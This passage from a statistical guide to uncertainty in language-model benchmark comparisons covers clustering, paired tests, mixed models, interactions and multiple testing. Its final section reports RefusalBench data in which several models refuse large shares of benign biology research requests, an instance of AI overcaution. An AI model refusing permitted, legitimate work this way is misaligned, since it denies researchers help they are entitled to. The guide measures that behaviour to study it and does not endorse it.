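The size of each effect depends on the prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which set out these methods for language model evaluations, works through a case where the prompts' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Differences between prompts then account for a third of the variance in single scores, and chance variation between answers to the same prompt accounts for the rest. The next table uses that proportion and assumes a correlation of 0.9 between the labs' success probabilities on shared prompts. Every row has 50 prompts per category for each lab.

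| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Standard error if all answers count as independent | Standard error clustered by prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different for each lab | 1 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Same for all labs | 1 | 10.2 | 8.5 |
| Different for each lab | 4 | 5.1 | 7.2 |
| Same for all labs | 4 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Different for each lab | 100 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Same for all labs | 100 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Sharing the prompts alone moves the interval for the 18-point estimate above zero, to between +1 and +35. Repeating the prompts also narrows the interval, but far less than the naive calculation implies. If the labs answer different prompts, no number of repeats will bring the standard error below 5.9 points, because there are still only 50 prompts per lab in each category. With shared prompts, the minimum standard error depends on how much the labs differ on individual prompts.

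Standard errors still need to be clustered by prompt when the regression includes a fixed effect for each prompt. The fixed effect removes the difficulty that all models share, but several models from one lab may still fail the same unusual prompts. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, show that fixed effects remove all the correlation within a cluster only if the common influence affects every observation in the cluster equally. They therefore advise using both fixed effects and clustered standard errors.

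### Clustered errors on published benchmarks

Many benchmarks contain groups of related questions, so standard errors should be clustered by group even when only one model is tested. Miller computed clustered and unclustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three such benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each reading passage. MGSM contains 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages.

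| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

The MGSM ratio corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same question, using the approximation above. With ten versions, even this modest correlation nearly doubles the standard error. Clustering makes little difference for RACE-H, which has a correlation of about 0.10 and only three or four questions per passage. Miller concludes that the intervals for reading-comprehension benchmarks in the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models were probably too narrow.

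When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends taking the difference between their scores on each question and computing the standard error of the average difference. If the models' separate standard errors are SE<sub>A</sub> and SE<sub>B</sub>, and their scores have a correlation of *r*, this paired standard error is

√(SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>² − 2*r* × SE<sub>A</sub> × SE<sub>B</sub>)

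Pairing two models' scores by question is the two-model case of clustering by prompt. If the models have equal standard errors and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference between them. Miller's example gives the reduction as a third, an arithmetic error that carries over into the advice on sample size. Under the example's assumptions, a benchmark needs about 730 questions, not Miller's 969, to detect a 3-point gap 80% of the time.

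Repeated answers are most useful when a benchmark is small. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, the smallest gap that the test would detect 80% of the time falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points when the number of answers per question rises from one to ten (13.2 and 7.5 before correcting the same slip). For multiple-choice questions that need no written reasoning, an evaluator can score the model by the probability it assigns to the correct answer instead of collecting repeated answers.

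Some evaluators instead set the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero. Miller advises against this. Suppose a model's chances of answering true/false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer, so a 60% chance becomes 100% and a 40% chance becomes 0%. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions cannot reduce it.

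### What current tools compute

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that performs many of these calculations on a table with one row per answer. It computes Wilson intervals, paired tests and the number of questions needed to detect a given gap, and it corrects for multiple comparisons. For clustered data it uses a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws whole clusters at random with replacement, recomputes the average each time and measures how much the averages vary.

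As a demonstration, Chandrahas reanalysed the published MMLU scores of nine models. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant after a correction for all 36 possible comparisons. One was the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Only the overall scores were public, so Chandrahas could not pair the models' answers to each question. Chandrahas notes that a paired test would probably find fewer non-significant gaps.

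evalci has no regression functions, so it doesn't support fixed effects, interaction terms or two-way clustering. But a simple contrast doesn't need regression software if all labs' models answer the same prompts. The difference for each prompt is Lab B's score minus the average score of Labs A and C. With one answer per prompt and the assumptions in the table of designs, the average difference has a standard error of 7.1 points in medicine, 6.7 in coding and 6.4 in law. The own-benchmark contrast is the average difference in medicine minus the mean of the average differences in coding and law, so its standard error is √(7.1² + 6.7²/4 + 6.4²/4) = 8.5 points.

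### Choosing the cluster

Standard errors clustered by prompt measure the uncertainty from testing these prompts rather than others like them. They are the right choice for claims about how the same models would do on new prompts.

In *The Analyst in the Prompt*, Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) use this design. They asked twelve models to rate 3,575 company filings while acting as various kinds of investor, such as a short seller. One of the scores was supposed to stay neutral whatever the role. They fitted separate regressions for each model, with a fixed effect for each filing, and clustered the standard errors by filing. The intervals therefore describe how each role would shift that model's scores on new filings. Across the twelve models, the shift was still 69% as large on average when all roles read identical passages, with a range from 44% to 89%. Clustering by filing does not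 measure how much that 69% would change with twelve different models.

Standard errors need to be clustered by model if the claim is about a lab's models in general. Suppose each lab enters four models, and the gap between a model's medicine score and its average score in coding and law has a standard deviation of 10 points among models from the same lab. The own-benchmark contrast compares four models from Lab B with eight from the other labs, so its standard error would be at least 10 × √(1/4 + 1/8) = 6.1 points, even with unlimited prompts.

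A claim about new prompts and new models needs *two-way clustering*, which allows for correlation between any two answers that share a prompt or a model. The analyst computes

*V*<sub>prompt</sub> + *V*<sub>model</sub> − *V*<sub>prompt and model</sub>

where each term comes from the sandwich formula with a different set of clusters. The last one groups only the answers by one model to one prompt, which the first two terms both count. Cameron and Miller warn against a common mistake, which is to use that last grouping alone. If each model answers each prompt once, every answer is then its own cluster and the calculation doesn't cluster at all. They also point out that the two-way method is only as reliable as the dimension with fewer clusters allows. With 2,000 prompts and 12 models, the relevant number is 12.

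Economists disagree about how to choose. Cameron and Miller describe a consensus in favour of larger clusters, up to the point where there are too few of them. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that larger clusters can make standard errors far too big, and that the choice should follow from two facts about the study:

- **Sampling:** does the population of interest contain clusters that are missing from the data?
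- **Assignment:** did whole clusters receive the treatment together, or did each unit receive it separately?

They say that if the answer to the first question is no and each unit received the treatment separately, there is no reason to cluster, even if clustering would change the result.

They illustrate this with a simulated population of ten million units in 100 clusters. A treatment raises the outcome by 1 in half the clusters and lowers it by 1 in the others, so the average effect is zero. They repeatedly drew a random 1% of all units and assigned the treatment unit by unit. The unclustered standard error was about 0.007, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time. The clustered standard error was 0.051, which made its intervals much wider than necessary, and they contained the true effect every time. But if the 100 clusters had been a random draw from 1,000, the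 clustered standard error would have been correct. The data look the same in both cases, so comparing the two standard errors cannot show which one to use.

For a company choosing between the three invented models, those models are the whole population, and clustering by prompt is enough. For someone who wants to predict the labs' next models, they are only a sample. If the claim is that publishing a benchmark gives a lab an advantage, the level at which publication is assigned matters most. Lab B's publication applies to all of its models at once, so the standard errors are clustered by lab.

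MacKinnon and colleagues agree that it never makes sense to use clusters smaller than the groups that received the treatment. In their simulations, clusters that were too small produced many false positives, and the problem got worse as the clusters grew. But in comparisons of AI labs, there are often too few of the safer, larger clusters for the formula to work.

### Why a handful of clusters is not enough

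The cluster-robust formula estimates the variance from differences between clusters, so it needs many clusters. Cameron and Miller say that "few" can mean fewer than 20 or fewer than 50, depending on the data. MacKinnon and colleagues reject any fixed threshold, because 20 clusters can be enough in good conditions but even 200 are too few in bad ones. In one simulation they cite, a single cluster held half the observations, and with 201 clusters, a test that should give false positives 5% of the time gave them almost 50% of the time. A comparison in which one lab supplies half of the models has a similar imbalance if the analyst clusters by lab.

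The worst case is a treatment that affects only one cluster, which happens in the invented dataset if an analyst clusters the own-benchmark regression by lab. Lab B's medicine cell has its own constant, so its residuals sum to zero. Lab B also has a lab effect, so its coding and law residuals together sum to zero as well. Lab B therefore contributes nothing to the estimated variance, although its medicine score is the main source of uncertainty. Labs A and C happen to fit the additive pattern perfectly, so they contribute nothing either, and the formula gives the 18-point estimate a standard error of zero. Real data would rarely give exactly zero, but MacKinnon and colleagues say that with one treated cluster the standard error can easily be too small by a factor of five or more.

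### Remedies and their limits

The simplest improvement is to replace 1.96 in the confidence interval with a larger number from the *t* distribution with *G* − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 2.20 for 12 clusters and 4.30 for 3. This helps, but it is often not enough.

CR2 and CR3, the cluster versions of HC2 and HC3, give better standard errors by enlarging the residuals of clusters with high leverage. Analysts can also compute CR3 by leaving out one cluster at a time and measuring how much the coefficient changes. In simulations, MacKinnon and colleagues usually found CR3 the most reliable of the sandwich formulas. Analysts often combine CR2 with an estimate of the degrees of freedom, which can be much lower than *G* − 1. Neither version solves the problem of a single treated cluster. If Lab B has only one model, leaving it out removes the own-benchmark indicator, so its coefficient can't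 be computed. MacKinnon and colleagues advise against trusting an estimate that depends on a single cluster in this way.

MacKinnon and colleagues recommend using the *wild cluster bootstrap* almost routinely. To test whether an own-benchmark advantage exists, the analyst would:

1. Fit the regression without the own-benchmark indicator, which imposes the assumption of no advantage.
2. For each cluster, toss a coin and either keep all its residuals or reverse all their signs.
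3. Add these residuals to the predictions to create artificial scores.
4. Fit the full regression to the artificial scores, and divide the own-benchmark coefficient by its cluster-robust standard error.
5. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often the result is further from zero than the same ratio in the real data.

Reversing the signs of all of a cluster's residuals together preserves the correlation between them. But three labs allow only 8 combinations of signs, too few for a useful test, whereas 12 models allow 4,096. The method also fails when few clusters have the treatment, but in the opposite direction, and with one treated cluster it almost never detects an effect, even a real one.

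*Randomization Inference* (2024) adds that the only known analysis of the method with a small, fixed number of clusters requires the explanatory variables to have similar distributions in every cluster. An own-benchmark indicator violates that condition because it equals 1 for some of Lab B's answers and 0 for all answers from other labs.

*Randomisation tests* compare the actual result with the results calculated as if other clusters had received the treatment, so they don't require a variance estimate. In the invented dataset, Lab B's medicine score is 12 points above its average in coding and law, while Labs A and C are both 6 points below theirs. Lab B has the largest figure of the three, which would happen by chance one time in three, so the *p*-value is 1/3. With three labs, it could not be lower, however large the advantage. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs at least 20 labs if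 only one of them published the benchmark.

A permutation test can give a low *p*-value when a lab has several models, but it treats those models as independent. If 4 of 12 models come from Lab B, there are 495 ways to choose 4 models, so the smallest possible *p*-value is about 0.002. If Lab B's models share training data or methods, they may all be good at medicine for a reason that has nothing to do with the benchmark, and the test would still give a low *p*-value.

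A permutation test helps more if several labs have published benchmarks. With four labs and one benchmark from each, there are 24 ways to match labs with benchmarks. If the true matching gives a larger average own-benchmark advantage than the other 23, the *p*-value is 1/24, or about 0.04. With five labs, it could be as low as 1/120. The test is exact only if every matching was equally likely, which is false if labs tend to publish benchmarks in fields where their models are already strong.

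### One model per lab

Each lab in the invented dataset has only one model, as do three of the six labs in the comparison of simulated fraud and sabotage described earlier. Testing that model on more prompts would measure it more precisely, but would not show how much another model from the same lab would differ from it. For these labs, that variation cannot be estimated from the data, whichever standard error is used.

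An analyst could borrow an estimate of the variation within labs from labs with several models. If that variation has a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the example with four models each, then the difference between Lab B's one model and the average of one model from each of the other two labs has a standard error of at least 10 × √(1 + 1/2) = 12.2 points. The interval for the 18-point difference would run from −6 to +42 even with unlimited prompts. This assumes that Lab B's models vary as much as other labs' models do, which the analyst cannot check with only one model from Lab B.

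## Reading the confidence intervals when prompt difficulty varies

Lab B's estimated advantage on its own medicine benchmark is 18 percentage points. With 50 separate prompts per category for each lab, the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.9 to +37.9 points. With 200 prompts, it runs from +8 to +28 points. Both intervals use the standard errors for unequal variances from the previous section.

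If the assumptions behind the standard error hold, about 95% of the 95% confidence intervals from many repeated evaluations would contain the true value. Any single interval either contains it or does not, as *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains. To say that the advantage has a 95% probability of lying in a certain range, an analyst needs a *credible interval*, which combines the data with an assumption about which values were plausible beforehand.

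The 50-prompt interval contains zero, so it leaves open whether Lab B has an advantage. The estimate of 18 points is equally far from 0 and 36, so the data are as compatible with a 36-point advantage as with none (*p* = 0.08 for each). If the true advantage were exactly 18 points, an evaluation of this size would give a significant result only about 42% of the time. A narrow interval around zero, such as −2 to +2, would be evidence that Lab B has no important advantage.

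In a real example from the documentation of vitals, an R package for evaluating language models, models from three labs each answered 25 programming questions three times. The odds of a better mark were 1.73 times as high for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet as for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with a 90% interval from 0.92 to 3.26. The result is not significant because the interval includes 1, which means no difference, but the interval also includes odds three times as high.

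If someone repeats an evaluation at the same sample size, the new estimate has only an 83% chance of falling inside the original 95% interval, because both estimates contain random error.

### These prompts or all similar prompts

Lab B's 58% in medicine is the best estimate of two quantities, the model's accuracy on these 50 prompts and its accuracy on all prompts of the same kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the first *benchmark accuracy* and the second *generalized accuracy*. The two estimates have different uncertainty.

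*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the two sources of error. *Prediction noise* is the variation between a model's answers to the same prompt, and *data noise* is the variation due to which prompts were drawn. Benchmark accuracy has only prediction noise, while generalized accuracy has both.

The following table gives the standard error of Lab B's 58%, in percentage points. In the first three rows, differences between prompts are assumed to account for a third of the variance in single scores, as in Miller's example in the previous section.

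| How the model answers the 50 prompts | Error for these prompts | Error for all similar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Once each | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| 4 times each | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| 100 times each | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Always the same answer to a given prompt | 0 | 7.0 |

The last row describes a deterministic model, which would get the same 29 of these 50 prompts right every time. Its score could still differ on another 50 prompts, because it succeeds on some prompts and fails on others. For a 0/1 score with an average of *p*, the total variance is *p*(1 − *p*), however it divides between the two kinds of noise. The interval from −1.9 to +37.9 would therefore be the same if every model in the invented dataset were deterministic.

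Wang illustrates this with two deterministic models that answer the same 100 true/false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. The second model is certainly better on those questions, but a model's score varies between sets of 100 questions with a standard deviation of 5, so a lead of 2 could easily disappear on another set. The same trade-off appeared in measurements on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, where data noise dominated at a sampling temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, but the total was similar.

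Benchmark accuracy is the right target when nobody cares about other prompts, as in Wang's examples of a driving test with a published list of questions and a set of important open problems. Most claims about labs are meant to apply beyond the benchmark's prompts. Wang criticizes the confidence intervals published with Terminal-Bench, a test of agents with fewer than 100 tasks, because they measure only prediction noise.

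Pairing two models' answers by prompt, as in the previous section, reduces the data noise in the gap between their scores. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, the gap between two typical models must be about 11 points to be significant if the analyst ignores the pairing. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers to each prompt lowers it to between 2 and 4.

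### The NIST study of 22 models

Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (multiple-choice questions in several languages). They compared ordinary averages with *generalized linear mixed models* (GLMMs). "Generalized" means that the regression can handle outcomes such as 0/1 scores, and "mixed" means that it contains both fixed and *random effects*. Random effects are constants that the analyst assumes to be draws from a common distribution. A simple GLMM for a benchmark is

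log-odds of success = constant + model effect + question effect

where the question effects follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero. The regression estimates the spread of that distribution as well as the individual effects.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, compares the methods on GPQA-Diamond. They gave similar accuracy estimates but intervals of different widths:

| Method | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalized accuracy |
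|---|---|---|
| Simple average, with standard deviation/√(number of questions) as its error | Too wide | Valid, but the widest |
| Average over repeated answers, without regression | Valid and much narrower | Valid and narrower |
| GLMM | Not compared | Narrowest, if its assumptions hold |

The simple average gives an interval that is too wide for benchmark accuracy because it counts differences between questions as uncertainty, even though the questions are fixed. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so anyone claiming that one lab beats another should say which accuracy they mean.

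The GLMM's extra precision depends on its assumptions. If a few questions are far harder than the rest, a normal distribution may fit the question difficulties badly, and the analyst could use one with heavier tails. Random question effects also assume that a question's difficulty is unrelated to which models answered it, which is true when every model answers every question. In the uneven evaluation of Labs A and B, where the stronger lab got most of the hard prompts, random effects would usually remove only part of the difference in difficulty, whereas fixed effects remove all of it.

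A GLMM also separates the variance between questions from the variance within them. Some of the tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently, but the table questions differed more from one another. Collecting repeated answers to each question would therefore help more on the logic task, while the table task needs more questions.

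The estimated difficulties can also reveal problems with a benchmark. Chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models, but estimated difficulty was only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. NIST suggests that people and models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. In either case, controlling for the labels would be a poor substitute for estimating difficulty from the models' answers.

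### Why one own benchmark cannot predict the next

"All similar prompts" means prompts from the same source with the same mix of difficulties. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, show how much the mix can matter. They place each question on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1, and measure how far, on average, the questions would have to move along the scale to match the mix that the analyst wants. They then prove that

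error in the gap between two models ≤ *L* × average distance

where *L* is the fastest rate at which the gap changes with difficulty. If the gap never changes faster than 30 points over the full scale, a distance of 0.10 can distort it by at most 3 points. In 10 of the 25 benchmarks they analysed, the distance from an even spread of difficulties was at least 0.10. An even spread is only a default, but a confidence interval does not cover this kind of error for any target mix.

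The problem is more serious for own-benchmark advantages. Lab B has published only one benchmark. Adding more medicine prompts would make the estimate of its advantage on that benchmark more precise, but would not show how much the advantage varies between benchmarks.

Suppose a lab's advantage varies across its own benchmarks with a standard deviation of 10 points. Even if we measured Lab B's 18-point advantage on its one benchmark exactly, using unlimited prompts, the estimate of its average advantage would have a standard error of 10 points. A prediction for its next benchmark would have a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1 points, which gives a 95% interval from −10 to +46. We can't check the assumed standard deviation with data from only one of Lab B's own benchmarks. With five, we could estimate it, and if it were 10 points, the standard error of the average would fall to 4.5 points.

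### Comparing two labs by their intervals

Two labs can differ by a statistically significant amount even when their confidence intervals overlap, though readers often take overlap to mean that the labs do not differ. In medicine, with 50 separate prompts for each lab, Lab A's interval runs from 42% to 70% and Lab C's from 23% to 49%, an overlap of 7 points. The gap of 20 points has a standard error of 9.8, so its interval runs from about 1 to 39 points and excludes zero.

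Two scores can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, because independent errors partly cancel. If both scores have the same standard error, their 95% intervals stop overlapping at a gap of 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors, but the gap is already significant at 1.96 × √2 = 2.77. If the errors are independent, intervals that do not overlap do imply a significant difference, so checking for overlap misses some real differences but rarely produces false positives.

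Wang offers a better shortcut for two models of similar strength that each answered the same prompts once. Across many benchmarks, the standard error of the gap between the models' scores was about the same as the standard error of one model's score. The gap is therefore significant roughly when one model's score lies outside the other's confidence interval. For scores near 60% on 500 prompts, the gap must be at least about 4.3 points.

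Another common mistake is to conclude that the gap between labs depends on the category because it is significant in one category and not in another. Suppose Labs A and B each answer 100 separate prompts per category. Lab A's 16-point lead in coding is significant (*p* = 0.009), but its 2-point deficit in medicine is not (*p* = 0.78). The difference between +16 and −2 is 18 points, with a standard error of 9.3 and a confidence interval from −0.2 to +36.2. The interval includes zero, so the evidence for an interaction is much weaker than it appears from the two *p*-values.

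*It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) gives a more extreme case. Two experiments of the same size have *p*-values of 0.005 and 0.2. Most researchers would regard the first as strong evidence and the second as no evidence. The estimates are 2.81 and 1.28 standard errors from zero, so they differ by (2.81 − 1.28)/√2 ≈ 1.1 standard errors of the difference, which chance could easily produce.

Two estimates of a lab's lead can be equal and still have very different *p*-values. If a lab leads by 3 points on both a small and a large benchmark, with standard errors of 2 points and 1 point, the *p*-values are 0.13 and 0.003. To test whether a lab's lead differs between categories, an analyst has to estimate the interaction and compute its confidence interval.

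### Narrow intervals near 0 or 100%

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found that the simple formula gave zero-width intervals for perfect scores in results from a 20-question test of tool use. With 20 questions, the formula also gives upper limits above 100% for scores between 84% and 100%.

They then simulated benchmarks for models whose true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often. Wilson intervals contained it close to 95% of the time, as did credible intervals calculated by assuming that every true rate was equally plausible beforehand. For a model that answers all 20 questions correctly, both methods give a lower limit of about 84%.

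A correctly calculated interval can still be misleading. Suppose all the labs score between 98% and 100% on 1,000 easy medicine prompts. Each interval is less than 2 points wide, but no lab can lead another by more than 2 points, however much better it is at difficult medicine. The scores show that all the labs are reliable on easy prompts, but they show little about which would do best on hard ones. A small interaction in such a category is therefore weak evidence that no lab has a special strength there. The same problem arises when every lab scores close to zero.

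### Why interactions need more data than overall gaps

Suppose two labs answer prompts in two categories, with *N* answers split equally between the four lab-category cells. Each answer has variance σ², and all errors are independent.

The overall gap between the labs is the difference between two averages of *N*/2 answers each. Its standard error is

√(σ²/(*N*/2) + σ²/(*N*/2)) = 2σ/√*N*

The interaction is the gap in one category minus the gap in the other. It combines four averages of only *N*/4 answers each, so its standard error is

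√(4 × σ²/(*N*/4)) = 4σ/√*N*

The interaction's standard error is therefore twice as large, and it takes four times as many answers to estimate the interaction as precisely as the overall gap. (If the "lab effect" means the gap in a reference category, as in some codings of the interactions, the ratio is √2 instead of 2.)

Interactions are also often smaller than overall gaps. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) assumes that the interaction is half as large as the main effect. Its standard error is twice as large, so the ratio of effect to standard error is a quarter as large, and restoring it takes 4² = 16 times the data. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has a 10% chance of detecting such an interaction. The few interactions that reach significance are overestimated by a factor of more than three on average, because only unusually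 large estimates are significant.

The factor of 16 depends on the assumed sizes. If the interaction is as large as the overall gap, it takes 4 times the data, and if it is twice as large, it takes the same amount. In coding and medicine together, Lab A leads Lab B by an average of 7 points and the interaction is 18, so here the interaction is actually easier to detect. Real advantages may well be smaller. This table shows how many prompts per category each lab would need for an 80% chance of detecting an own-benchmark advantage in the invented dataset:

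| True advantage | Prompts per category for each lab |
|---|---|
| 18 points | 125 |
| 9 points | 500 |
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 3 points | 4,500 |

The numbers apply when each lab gets separate prompts and gives one answer to each. Under the previous section's assumptions, they would be about 30% lower if all labs got the same prompts.

Analysts sometimes give a follow-up study the same sample size as the first, which is usually far too small. Suppose, in an example adapted from the research methods blog Data Colada, that 50 prompts per lab were enough to find a gap between two labs in one category. Showing with the same reliability that the gap is 70% smaller in another category takes about 200 prompts for each lab in each category, or 800 in total instead of 100.

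### Searching through many interactions

A comparison of eight labs in five categories has 40 interactions. If all of them were zero, each 95% interval would have a 5% chance of excluding zero, so an analyst should expect about two false findings. With 40 independent intervals, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%. Interactions in one table are not independent, because they sum to zero across labs and categories, but this does not change the expected number of false findings.

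The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 40 tests, each *p*-value has to be below 0.00125, and each interval extends 3.23 standard errors from its estimate instead of 1.96. If Lab B's 18-point advantage were the most striking of the 40 estimates, its corrected interval with 200 prompts per category would run from about 2 to 34. With 100 prompts per category, the advantage would no longer be significant.

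The *Benjamini–Hochberg* correction is less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, rather than the chance of reporting any false finding at all. The analyst sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/40, the next with 0.05 × 2/40, and so on. The largest *p*-value below its limit counts as significant, along with all the smaller ones.

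*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies this correction to its main tests, including one interaction between test conditions. It labels the other analyses exploratory and reports their uncorrected *p*-values. This division is reasonable if the researchers chose the main tests before they saw the results. Otherwise, they could keep a favoured result significant by labelling the failed tests exploratory, so that the correction covers fewer tests.

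*Dunnett's test* compares several models with one baseline and needs a smaller correction than testing every pair. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) uses it after fitting a GLMM to yes/no answers about 200 research papers, and reports no significant difference between four models and the baseline, Gemini 3.1 Pro. This doesn't show that the models are equally good, because the outcome in the regression, as written, is the answer itself rather than whether it was correct. Two models could answer yes equally often and still disagree about many papers.

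### Partial pooling

Corrections for multiple testing make intervals wider but leave the estimates unchanged, so the largest of 40 estimates will still usually be too large. *Partial pooling* changes the estimates themselves. The analyst treats the interactions as random effects with a mean of zero and a standard deviation τ, which the regression estimates from all of them together. For an interaction estimated separately with a standard error SE, the pooled estimate is roughly

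separate estimate × τ²/(τ² + SE²)

Noisy estimates move a long way towards zero, and precise ones hardly move. Suppose many labs have published benchmarks and Lab B's 18 points are one of the estimates. The pooled estimate depends on how much the labs' true advantages vary:

| τ, the standard deviation of true advantages | Pooled estimate with 50 prompts | Pooled estimate with 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|
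| 5 points | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| 10 points | 8.9 | 14.3 |
| 20 points | 14.3 | 16.9 |

With 50 prompts and τ = 10, the 95% credible interval runs from −5 to +23. If the assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true advantage lies in this interval. When all the true interactions are close to zero, the regression tends to estimate a small τ and shrink every estimate strongly, so partial pooling produces fewer false findings in a large table.

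Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues used this approach in *DEPART* (May 2026) to study why models do worse in some languages. They tested seven open-weight models on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages. Their regression has a fixed effect for each benchmark and random effects for models, languages and every pairing of model, language and benchmark. It also includes measured features, such as a language's script and how many pieces a model splits the language's words into. They fitted the regression separately to the nine language-understanding benchmarks and the six reasoning benchmarks.

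| Source of variation | Understanding | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 66.7% | 12.7% |
| Interaction of benchmark and model | 13.6% | 46.3% |
| Interaction of model and language | 6.9% | 9.4% |
| Everything else | 12.8% | 31.6% |

On the reasoning benchmarks, the interactions between benchmark and model had a standard deviation of about 12 points, compared with 6 for the models' overall effects. A model's average over these benchmarks therefore poorly predicts its score on any one of them. Uppadhyay and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks test different abilities and that evaluators should report each one separately. Part of the interaction could also come from format, since two of the six benchmarks require a written solution to a mathematics problem and the other four are multiple choice.

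The six reasoning benchmarks and seven models alone give 42 interactions, and the languages add hundreds more. The researchers chose random effects because separate constants would overfit cells with little data. They left out the three-way interaction of model, benchmark and language because, with one score per combination, it would be indistinguishable from random error. They acknowledge that their estimates of how strongly word-splitting affects each model are heavily shrunk because they had only seven models.

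Shrinkage towards zero assumes that, before seeing the data, the analyst has no reason to expect any particular interaction to be larger than the others. It also usually assumes that the interactions are normally distributed, which can shrink a single real outlier too much. An analyst has reason to expect a lab to do better on its own benchmark, so pooling that interaction with all the others violates the first assumption. In a table of eight labs and five categories where only one cell is a lab's own benchmark, the other 39 cells largely determine τ. If the interactions in those cells are small, the regression will shrink even a real own-benchmark advantage towards zero.

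The analyst can avoid this by including a fixed effect for labs' results on their own benchmarks, like the indicator *d* in the invented dataset, and pooling only the remaining interactions. If several labs have published benchmarks, the analyst can let each lab's advantage vary around that fixed effect, so that noisy estimates shrink towards the average own-benchmark advantage instead of towards zero.

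## Refusal rates of 18 models, measured in percentage points and in odds

The regressions so far have mostly measured gaps between labs in percentage points, but many published evaluations use odds. The choice can determine whether a lab appears to behave differently in one category. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) compares how often AI models refuse biology research requests, and some of its results point in opposite directions on the two scales.

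### The prompts and the answers

The benchmark has 141 prompts in 47 sets of three. Each set contains the same kind of protein-design task at three risk levels: *benign*, *borderline* and *dual-use* (legitimate research that someone could misuse). The tasks fall into eight subject areas, such as predicting structures, designing enzymes and writing analysis scripts. Each model answered every prompt five times, and a panel of three other models sorted the answers into five classes, from full compliance to direct refusal.

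The main regression uses 12,684 answers by 18 models from 12 labs. Four of the models are Anthropic's. These are the refusal rates of ten of the 18:

| Model (lab) | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 75.0% |
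| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 32.3% | 91.5% | 100.0% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (OpenAI) | 4.3% | 15.7% | 42.1% | 20.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

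The paper defines its yes/no measure of refusal in two ways. In the methods section, refusals are direct refusals and empty or off-topic answers. In the results section, they are direct refusals and indirect ones, where the model deflects or answers a different question. The rates for single models follow the second definition, but the published averages for Anthropic and the other labs match the first. The choice of definition hardly changes the averages. The other labs' models refused 25.2% of dual-use prompts under the first definition and 25.9% under the second. The rates for single models can change more. GPT-5.4 Mini's dual-use rate is 31.0% under the first definition and 42.1% under the second.

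### Odds and logistic regression

The *odds* of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, *p*/(1 − *p*). Refusal rates of 50%, 80% and 99% correspond to odds of 1, 4 and 99. An *odds ratio* is one group's odds divided by another's.

*Logistic regression* describes the logarithm of the odds as a sum of constants. The regression in RefusalBench is

log-odds of refusal = constant + *b* × (1 for Anthropic, 0 for other labs) + subject effect + risk effect

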